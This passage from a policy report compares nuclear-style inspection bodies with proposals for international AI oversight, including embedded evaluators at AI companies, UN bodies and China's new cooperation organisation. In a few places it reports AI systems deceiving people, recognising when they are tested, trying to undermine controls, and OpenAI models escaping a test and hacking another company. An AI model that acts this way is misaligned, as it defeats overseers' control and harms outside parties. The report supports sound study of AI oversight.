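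Six outsiders had enough access to form a view of a sensitive question, which is encouraging. Public accountability was weaker, because readers have to take much of the outsiders' reasoning on trust. The IAEA also keeps what states tell it confidential, so secrecy alone does not make an inspection worthless. But the IAEA answers to a board of governments, and METR has no similar body overseeing it.

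OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators, especially since OpenAI had acted voluntarily,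 but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

Who should pay for inspection is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, roughly what the IAEA's regular budget provides for safeguards worldwide. Lack of money is therefore not a good reason for the industry to avoid inspection, though inspectors may find it harder to criticise the industry if it pays them. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may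 see or how they should report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and, most importantly, METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. Gyges wrote this before the access began, and METR's report shows that an evaluator without authority can still find out and publish something useful, but the objection about authority still holds. OpenAI and Anthropic also sought control over what evaluators could publish, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Radar Digital's summary of a Reuters investigation.

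A legal right of access would take these decisions away from the company. A safeguards agreement requires a state to give the IAEA access even when the state expects to dislike the findings, and the IAEA's board can treat a refusal as a violation. A government can still refuse, as Iran has, but everyone then knows it is breaking a rule. An AI company breaks no such rule when it turns away a voluntary evaluator or never invites one. A law could require companies to give a regulator's inspectors access, including to evidence withheld from the public, so that someone outside the company could check whether that evidence supports the published conclusion.

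## Is nuclear energy a good model for governing AI?

Even if inspectors could check everything that matters about AI, governments would still have to create an agency and agree to admit its inspectors. People usually cite the history of nuclear energy as a precedent for this too. But those who recommend the IAEA as a model have wanted very different bodies, and many of them argue directly from how dangerous they claim AI is to how it should be governed.

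### Who has called for an "IAEA for AI"?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, made one of the first detailed proposals for an international AI body. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) that would spread the benefits of AI and enforce a few worldwide bans.

The idea became popular in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That May, AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk from AI alongside nuclear war, according to RSIS (2023), a research institute in Singapore. In the same month, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and limit their release. Watson, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, quoted their phrase in arguing that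 the IAEA model had already failed. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unlike the IAEA, the commission is a national body and licenses reactors.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Citing experts' warnings, he called AI an "existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", according to Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk*. Backovsky and Bryson surveyed that year's debate for CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade. They listed the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters and several nuclear experts among the opponents.

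In 2024 the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger proposed an International Data-Based Systems Agency with more power than the IAEA has. It would help decide which AI products companies may sell. In *AI needs UN oversight*, he chose the IAEA as the model, calling it one of the few UN agencies with "teeth" and crediting it with curbing nuclear research after Hiroshima. But the IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, does not approve products, and depends on the Security Council to punish anyone. Chesterman quotes the agency's own history, which calls it "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race.

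Kirchschläger and a co-author also considered the civil aviation agency as a model, in a brief for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advises the G20. They doubted it would suit AI, because aviation is a self-contained industry and AI is used in many. Nuclear energy is fairly self-contained too, so their objection also applies to the IAEA.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb. Hassabis called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as an example, though according to Lawfare he had earlier favoured a "CERN for AI". The defence researchers Horowitz and Kahn recount the exchange in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), one of the most thorough attacks on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

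In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She also wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future. Tonga had nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and former trade minister of Ecuador. AFP's story, published by Lrytas as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), mentions no post at the IAEA and no plan for a similar agency. Her comparison with weapons also differs from the usual one, because the IAEA does not regulate the nuclear powers' bombs.

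The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was a candidate for UN secretary-general, but has not led the calls for an AI version of the agency. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* reports that Grossi has said relatively little about how to govern AI, which he calls "in and by itself neutral". The article's author runs a company that sells AI tools to diplomats, and wants the UN to use more such tools.

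Several of the best-known supporters now ask for less than they did. Altman proposed a US-led forum in July 2026, a month after Hassabis suggested a US-led standards body. Guterres still wants verification, and warned in September that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In November he asked the Security Council for common safety baselines and ways to verify risks, and eventually a framework with "credible and independent oversight". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he mentioned nuclear energy only as one of several technologies that people trust because governments hold the makers to account. He hoped for the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework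 within a year* (2026).

Proposals for an international AI body have become less ambitious while AI has become more capable. The most likely reason is politics, since the United States objected even to a UN scientific panel.

### Chesterman's agency, before and after

Chesterman's own proposal changed in a similar way. In 2021, it included three features of the IAEA: a bargain that gives weaker countries a reason to join, a short list of prohibitions, and a small governing board that meets several times a year and judges whether members comply.

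Under the list's three "red lines", states would ban weapons that select and kill people without meaningful human control, AI systems that pose a real risk of becoming uncontrollable, and the deployment of any system that nobody can trace to a legally responsible person or company. The agency could coordinate the response to emergencies and share information about rogue systems, much as the IAEA has kept a database of lost and stolen nuclear material since 1995.

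Chesterman knew of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's plan to start with an informal organisation, but thought that less ambitious proposals like it lacked "both the normative teeth and the aspiration to universalism" that the problem required. Five years later, in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) recommended something close to that plan. They kept the name IAIA but did not mention the IAEA. Chesterman and Wendy Hall, the former ACM president, had both been involved in the HLAB, the UN advisory body that in 2024 decided against recommending an agency.

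| | Chesterman, 2021 | Chesterman and Hall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Enforces a few bans, shares the benefits of AI, sets safety standards | Collects evidence, supports common tests and incident reporting, trains regulators, shares information about frontier risks |
| Power | Authority from states, with enforcement in stages | No enforcement described; it would not license every model |
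| How it starts | A bargain among states, including the most advanced | A coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society and companies |
| The United States and China | Central to the bargain | Indispensable in the long run, but unable to block the start |

The 2026 text is a newspaper article and may omit enforcement for lack of space, but the body it describes could do all its listed work without entering any laboratory. It could begin with the existing network of national AI institutes, which already develop shared methods of measurement. It would therefore be easier to set up than the 2021 agency, and much less like the IAEA.

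Chesterman and Hall argue that voluntary commitments are no substitute for public authority. But their coalition would have little authority of its own unless its members passed laws requiring companies to cooperate. They hope it would gain legitimacy over time, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith hoped the IAIO would.

### What researchers learn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), is the widest review of academic work on the comparison. It examines 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, and sorts them into four problem areas. The table gives one lesson from each area. Hatz does not grade the evidence, so the last column is this report's judgement, based on what the review reports.

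| Problem area | One lesson | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The early years of a technology | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan | Fairly well, but it comes from one case with several causes |
| Security and strategy | Countries may hold back if rivals can sabotage their AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter one another | Weakly; it is a theory that nobody has tested on AI |
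| International institutions | Control physical inputs such as chips, because software is harder to monitor | Moderately; the reasoning is good, but a released model can spread without more chips |
| National safety rules | Make developers show that a risk is below a set limit before they go ahead | Best of the four, because several industries have long experience of safety regulation |

The best-supported advice therefore comes from national regulation of nuclear power stations, aviation and medicine rather than from the IAEA. A government could adopt it without waiting for a treaty. In this respect, Altman's idea of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI has more evidence behind it than the better-known call for an IAEA for AI.

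The lessons conflict on other subjects, including secrecy. One historical study found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in trying to keep nuclear fission research secret before the bomb existed. Another noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and concluded that AI developers could not rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind. It would therefore be unwise to put off safety work until just before a powerful system is ready. A third study argued that secrecy can do harm by preventing good decisions and destroying trust.

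All these studies draw on a single history, so nobody can test whether the Baruch Plan would have succeeded with a different Soviet leader or without the Cold War. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory closely, or that made no recommendations for AI. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they probably favour authors who find the comparison useful.

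Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many warn against copying any one institution. Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), expect several overlapping bodies, similar to Kerry and colleagues' network.

Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it gives researchers a precise vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, draws their attention to plans that have failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable, since serious people once proposed international ownership of the nuclear industry. These benefits do not require AI to resemble uranium, so they are good reasons to study nuclear history but weak reasons to copy the IAEA. If a comparison counts as useful both when it holds and when it fails, a government cannot rely on its usefulness to decide which institution to build.

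### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make the nuclear comparison may be claiming any of three things:

- **Danger.** AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
- **Control.** Governments can limit AI by the same means, such as declarations, inspections and restrictions on materials.
- **Founding.** Governments could create an institution for AI in the way they created the IAEA.

The statement of May 2023 was only about the danger of AI, which it compared to pandemics as well as nuclear war. Governments fight pandemics with vaccines and disease monitoring, and nobody argues that they should copy nuclear safeguards because the threat is so large. Civil aviation does not threaten humanity's survival, yet an international agency audits how well states oversee it. A government's support for AI inspections therefore need not depend only on how dangerous it thinks AI is compared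 with nuclear weapons, but also on whether it thinks inspections would work.

### Is AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons?

When the debate began, critics could reasonably call the danger hypothetical. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI". They contrasted this with nuclear weapons, whose effects scientists can calculate. By recent estimates, fewer than 100 of these weapons could destroy the conditions for human life. They also feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

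This objection has weakened, because critics can no longer call loss of control purely hypothetical. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The same summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company. Neither shows that AI could destroy humanity, but both are evidence of the kind of failure that worried people in 2023.

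Another difference is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and having even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's military and economic value instead rises gradually with its quality, as with engines or aircraft. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they called the concept ambiguous and unproven. The main disagreement about AI's danger is now over how far away superintelligence is. Governments can correct their rules as they learn if progress stays gradual. If one developer could gain a decisive lead, the nuclear comparison would become much stronger, but there might be little time to negotiate.

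### Could the same means control it?

The most common objection to the nuclear model is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero add that no particular ability separates a harmful AI system from a peaceful one. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A nuclear power station, by contrast, can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its used fuel.

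Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. Röhrlich observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. Japan's Rokkasho plant, for example, is designed to extract plutonium for civilian fuel, but plutonium can also be used in weapons.

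Governments could draw lines for AI too, for instance around the ability to design a biological weapon, though they would have to keep revising them. The objection is therefore strongest against a single agency for all AI. A bank regulator already understands loans, so an international inspector would add little to the oversight of AI used in lending. The objection is weaker against an agency that covers only frontier models. But it has become harder to answer as single models have taken on more kinds of work, because restricting a dangerous model now also restricts more useful work.

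The private sector's lead in AI is a more serious obstacle. States controlled the riskiest nuclear technology when the IAEA began, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A state that signs an AI treaty is therefore making commitments about laboratories it does not own. Chesterman explains that under general international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other countries, but it is not directly responsible for everything a private company does.

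Treaties can change that. Since 1972 a state has had to pay for damage on the ground from any space object launched from its territory. The Outer Space Treaty also makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would encourage governments to supervise developers. Responsibility would be harder to prove for AI, because investigators can usually identify a fallen rocket but may not be able to trace a harmful AI system to its owner. Chesterman's red line on traceability would help with this.

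Companies are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on limits for gene-splicing experiments. Many countries soon adopted these limits as laws or conditions for funding. Almost all the scientists worked for public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers could attend one meeting. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and wrote a set of principles, but Chesterman describes the set as one of dozens and as hard to monitor among competing companies.

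This objection has grown more than any other. Chesterman and Hall now describe AI governance as "primarily a public-private problem", and reject the common view that China is the main obstacle. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI fit this description because they are there with the companies' permission. Inspections would still be possible, but an agency would depend on national laws that compel companies to cooperate.

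Doubts about the IAEA's methods have also grown in the nuclear field. Afina and Lewis opposed copying the agency, but they called its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. In 2023 they still counted Iran among the countries where the agency had helped prevent the spread of weapons. Inspectors have not seen Iran's most worrying uranium since June 2025. The Iranian case makes the IAEA a less reassuring model than it seemed when these calls began, though it does not show that inspections are useless.

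Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which could inspire a system of gradual releases, audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they suggest a scientific body like the climate panel, or a larger role for the ITU, whose members regularly revise their binding rules on radio. Horowitz and Kahn also name the drug regulator and the ITU, and add the civil aviation agency. These examples suit ordinary products better than the IAEA does. But a drug regulator needs the power to keep a product off the market, and its methods would not catch an AI model that a company used only internally.

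### Does an agency need a catastrophe first?

AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments that they must act. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, concludes from nuclear history that states must agree on what a threat is, and that it is credible, before they will act together. This objection to founding an agency applies however dangerous AI actually is.

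Röhrlich calls the story that Hiroshima shocked governments into action "too simple". Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop the bomb from spreading, and they were as unsure about the future of nuclear energy as politicians now are about AI. Governments also took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority. If the shock of Hiroshima had been enough, the Baruch Plan should have succeeded in 1946, when the memory was freshest.

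A disaster can still speed up a narrow agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. By that September, governments had concluded a treaty requiring them to report such accidents, and it came into force a month later. Chesterman expected governments to accept a similar duty soon after the first real AI emergency, if they had not already done so. Such a duty would be useful, but much weaker than a right to inspect.

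One of Stewart's two conditions is now closer to being met than the other, because more people accept that the threat is credible. A-Baki told AFP that everybody knows AI is a problem. But people do not agree on what the threat is. A-Baki spoke of a third world war. In November Guterres warned the Security Council about dangers including automated targeting and the spread of falsehoods. Chesterman and Hall listed a cyberattack, a financial shock, mass unemployment and a biological incident as possible first crises. The IAEA's inspectors looked mainly for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency that tried to prevent everything on these lists would have no such focus, so its founders would do better to choose one or two dangers that most governments already fear.

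### Can governments trade benefits for restraint?

The IAEA helps members with nuclear technology in return for accepting checks. Chesterman thinks a similar bargain would suit AI, and that the name of the ITU's "AI for Good" summits echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that refuse to join.

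An agency can only win access for its inspectors by offering something that governments cannot easily get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as basically an export cartel, which works because its members control plutonium and enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI. Smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and every restriction gives the excluded country a reason to build its own chips. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best. If those are good enough for most businesses and armies, few governments will accept inspections in return for something slightly better.

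The reply is that free models do not help much without computers, electricity and trained people. Developing countries lack large computing clusters, as the HLAB found, so an agency that offered computing power would have something to trade. The bargain looks less promising for China than for Kenya, even though China's restraint would matter more, because China can build most of what it needs.

Sharing technology for peaceful use can also help countries build weapons. Law and Ho's article on the IAEA's two missions cites two studies, *Talking peace, making weapons* and *Spreading temptation*, that link civilian nuclear help with weapons programmes. A country that learns to run a reactor also trains physicists who could work on weapons. With AI the overlap is greater, because a country needs much the same chips and skills for a medical model as for a cyberweapon. An agency could reduce this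 risk by offering supervised access to computers in shared centres and keeping ownership of the chips.

The original promise of nuclear energy was also exaggerated. Its supporters hoped for electricity "too cheap to meter", but Chesterman judges that nuclear assistance achieved more in medicine and farming than in power generation. Poorer countries may remember this if an AI agency promises to transform their economies.

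### Should one agency both promote and control AI?

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask whether a body that both promotes and controls a technology, as the IAEA does, would work for AI. Hatz counts them among those who think it wrong simply to copy an existing institution, partly because software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not.

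Röhrlich's history gives another reason for caution. Eisenhower's proposal was partly meant to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, and to turn the public's attention from bombs to power stations. AI companies could use an agency in the same way. The IAEA's early board members were often the heads of national nuclear agencies, who were enthusiastic about nuclear power. Diplomats concerned with budgets and the spread of weapons replaced them only later. If the first governors of an AI agency came from technology ministries and companies, the agency might take just as long to become strict.

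A writer for Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, recommends the IAEA as a precedent for China's new World AI Cooperation Organization because the IAEA had to promote a technology and restrain it at the same time, not because AI resembles nuclear energy. This use of the comparison is sound because it depends on how the institution works.

But rich countries hardly need an agency to promote AI, since companies already spend heavily on promoting it. The agency would reduce the conflict if it promoted AI only in countries that lack access, and if different people led the promotion and the inspections. That would preserve the bargain without making the inspectors responsible for promoting AI.

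### Would rivals cooperate, and on equal terms?

Cooperation between rivals during the Cold War offers some encouragement. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon so that nobody can use it without permission. In 1972 the two governments also agreed, without either having to give up any ships, to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other and to warn of risky manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could similarly warn each other about AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

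Rules on behaviour are easier to accept than limits on technology, but they are easy to break in secret. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Klyman and Piliero cite this as a success for diplomacy, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

Safety technology can also be hard to share. One study in Hatz's review found that more complicated technology requires more trust between the two sides, because engineers may reveal secrets when they explain it. A lock on a bomb is fairly simple, while a method for controlling an advanced AI model might show a rival how to build a better one. According to another study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Cold War cooperation shows that enemies can agree on safety, but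 it depended on a shared fear that the United States and China do not yet have about AI.

Chesterman and Hall think countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could build an institution without the United States and China, which would join later. This reverses the IAEA's history, in which the United States and the Soviet Union discussed the plan first and smaller countries joined afterwards. Starting with the smaller group would be quicker, and its members could do useful work on tests and incident reports. But they could not promise restraint on behalf of the countries where most frontier developers are.

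Compulsory nuclear inspections took a quarter of a century after Hiroshima to arrive, and that slow pace has become a stronger objection to following the same path for AI. AI has changed a great deal in the three years since OpenAI's leaders made their call. Röhrlich observes that states chose the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. An AI agency would probably also begin with weak powers and improve them after failures, but its members might not have decades to do so.

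The nuclear regime also secured agreement by giving permanent privileges to five states, which promised only to negotiate about disarmament "in good faith". Governments made a similar concession after smallpox was eradicated in 1980, letting the United States and Russia keep their stocks of the virus while all other known stocks were destroyed. Chesterman considers such privileges one of the hardest parts of designing an institution, because powerful states will not join without them and other states resent them.

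The resentment could be worse with AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. A limit on new training runs would therefore preserve their lead if they could keep their existing models. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still build power stations and hospitals, and lost little that their citizens would have used. But giving up the right to train advanced AI might mean giving up a large part of a country's future economy, so a country would want much more in return than Eisenhower offered.

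## Which of these tasks do existing bodies already do, and would governments accept more?

International bodies already do, or plan to do, much of the easier work. A UN panel assesses the science, a network of government institutes compares ways of testing models, and a new organisation in Shanghai plans to help poorer countries use AI. None of the three appears to have the power to inspect companies or punish governments. Some governments now want international bodies to do more, but few have said what they would give up in return.

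### The UN's panel and dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI in a resolution, cited here in Russian as *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025).

One existing body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN Secretary-General proposes its 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, not on behalf of their governments. They review existing research on civilian AI and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore warn that models are getting better at helping people make weapons, but they can't tell governments to license those models.

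The panel produced a preliminary report in July 2026. In the summary (United Nations, *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту*, 2026), it undertakes to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and calls the potential benefits of AI enormous. Balance is a sensible aim for scientists whose readers include the US and Chinese governments, but it does not make up for missing evidence, and the members cannot demand data from developers.

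The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member, with companies, researchers and civil society also taking part. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next session is due in New York in 2027. Governments compare what they are doing, and the two co-chairs write a summary. Because the summary is the chairs' own, the 193 member states don't have to spend a long time negotiating its wording, but it also doesn't commit any of them to anything.

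### The measurement network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is much smaller. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The institutes test models together and compare their methods. This is useful because a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language, and two competent testers can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test differently. If institutes agree on a method, a government can be more confident in results from abroad.

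But the network isn't based on a treaty, and it cannot order a member to adopt a method or a company to hand over a model. Access to models depends on each member's own legal powers, so Kenya can learn from some of the world's best testers, but its membership doesn't give it the right to test any models.

The network took its present name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute had earlier that year. The United States was still a member then, though it later opposed the UN panel. An American administration that dislikes global governance may more readily accept technical work if the members call it measurement.

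### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The first signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). India was not among them, which András Hárs, writing for Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributed partly to the membership of Pakistan, which buys many of its weapons from China.

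Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed the agreement on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the organisation has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting.

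With 38 members, at least 26 must attend. If exactly 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 members, fewer than half the total, could carry a decision. Under this rule alone, no single country, including China, could block the others. This makes the procedure stronger than that of many international bodies, where one objection can stop a proposal.

What the Council can decide about matters more, and here the organisation looks weak. The agreement sets out its purposes, principles, functions, structure, voting and membership. According to 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the organisation has three priorities:

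- helping developing countries build AI capacity, through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source software;
- supporting the UN and its existing agreements on digital technology.

The RCC, a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, gives a slightly different list. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) names the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The agreement also commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These are familiar AI principles, stated without a test of whether anyone has met them.

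None of these accounts mentions inspectors, penalties or rules that bind companies. 孙 and 周 describe a platform for exchange and cooperation that will put no "unnecessary" limits on members' AI development. That wording could allow limits that members consider necessary, but a government would be unlikely to give this assurance about an inspectorate. Iran signed while it was denying IAEA inspectors access to its enriched uranium, so it presumably did not expect the new organisation to send inspectors.

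Inspection would also conflict with the policy of China, the organisation's sponsor. In July 2026 China submitted a paper on "respecting digital sovereignty", the principle that every country may choose its own path in digital technology, to a UN meeting (ChinaTechNews.com, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in China, described a much more powerful organisation with the same name in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang argues for binding safety standards for high-risk civilian AI, with checks on compliance. A separate facility would evaluate frontier models, and members would share a pool of computing power. Affected communities, developers and governments would have equal voices on an advisory council.

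Huang would start with a general convention and add protocols later, so that members could take on more duties as they came to agree. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, signing a vague convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, with binding limits on particular chemicals, two years later. The Shanghai agreement could be the first step in such a process, but the ozone protocol succeeded because powerful governments wanted limits, and China has promised members the opposite.

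Members can expect some practical help. President Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were split equally among the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. That could greatly improve a small ministry's understanding of AI, but it would not be enough to build an AI industry.

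In August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). An analyst for CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, judged China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" but thought Europe would be unwise to dismiss it. That seems right, because the organisation has no record yet but does have a treaty, a headquarters and a rich sponsor, which the Global Partnership on AI never had.

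### Matching bodies to tasks

The three bodies cover only some of the seven tasks of an operational body. The table also lists the other bodies that do part of this work.

| Task | Who does it now | What no international body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The UN panel | Make companies share their data |
| Set standards | The ITU, ISO and IEC, with the Shanghai organisation planning to join in | Make anyone follow a standard |
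| Test models | Members of the measurement network, the EU's AI Office, and evaluators whom companies invite | Require a test of any unreleased model |
| Collect incident reports | The EU's AI Office and some American states; the OECD tracks public reports | Make a developer or a government warn other countries |
| Certify | Private auditors, who certify how companies manage AI | Audit how well a state regulates its developers |
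| Enforce | National and state authorities, and the EU | Penalise a state or a company |
| Spread access | UN agencies, and soon the Shanghai organisation | Guarantee anyone computing power |

The largest gaps are in incident response, monitoring and enforcement, which the HLAB expected to take longest. Governments have shared work that needs expertise or money, but not work that needs authority over companies.

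The EU is a partial exception, but its members already shared courts, a market and a legislature, so other countries would struggle to copy it quickly.

Many more states have accepted binding duties that inspectors don't check. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Its first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and, under President Biden, the United States. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties.

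The treaty shows that governments will sometimes accept binding commitments on AI, but they agreed partly because it requires little of them in the hardest areas. It exempts activities that protect national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. If a government chose badly, other governments would question it at a conference.

### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

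At the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Guterres told reporters there that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing the risks.

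Guterres wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Including near misses is useful because other developers could learn as much from a loss of control that hurts nobody as from a disaster, yet California's law leaves such cases out. Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune.

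This is a request for a framework, which could mean anything from a treaty to a shared checklist. As 谭 recounts, Guterres also said that no single model for managing AI risks would suit every country, and he asked for comparable assessments and common terms. He did not say who would do the independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to his deadline.

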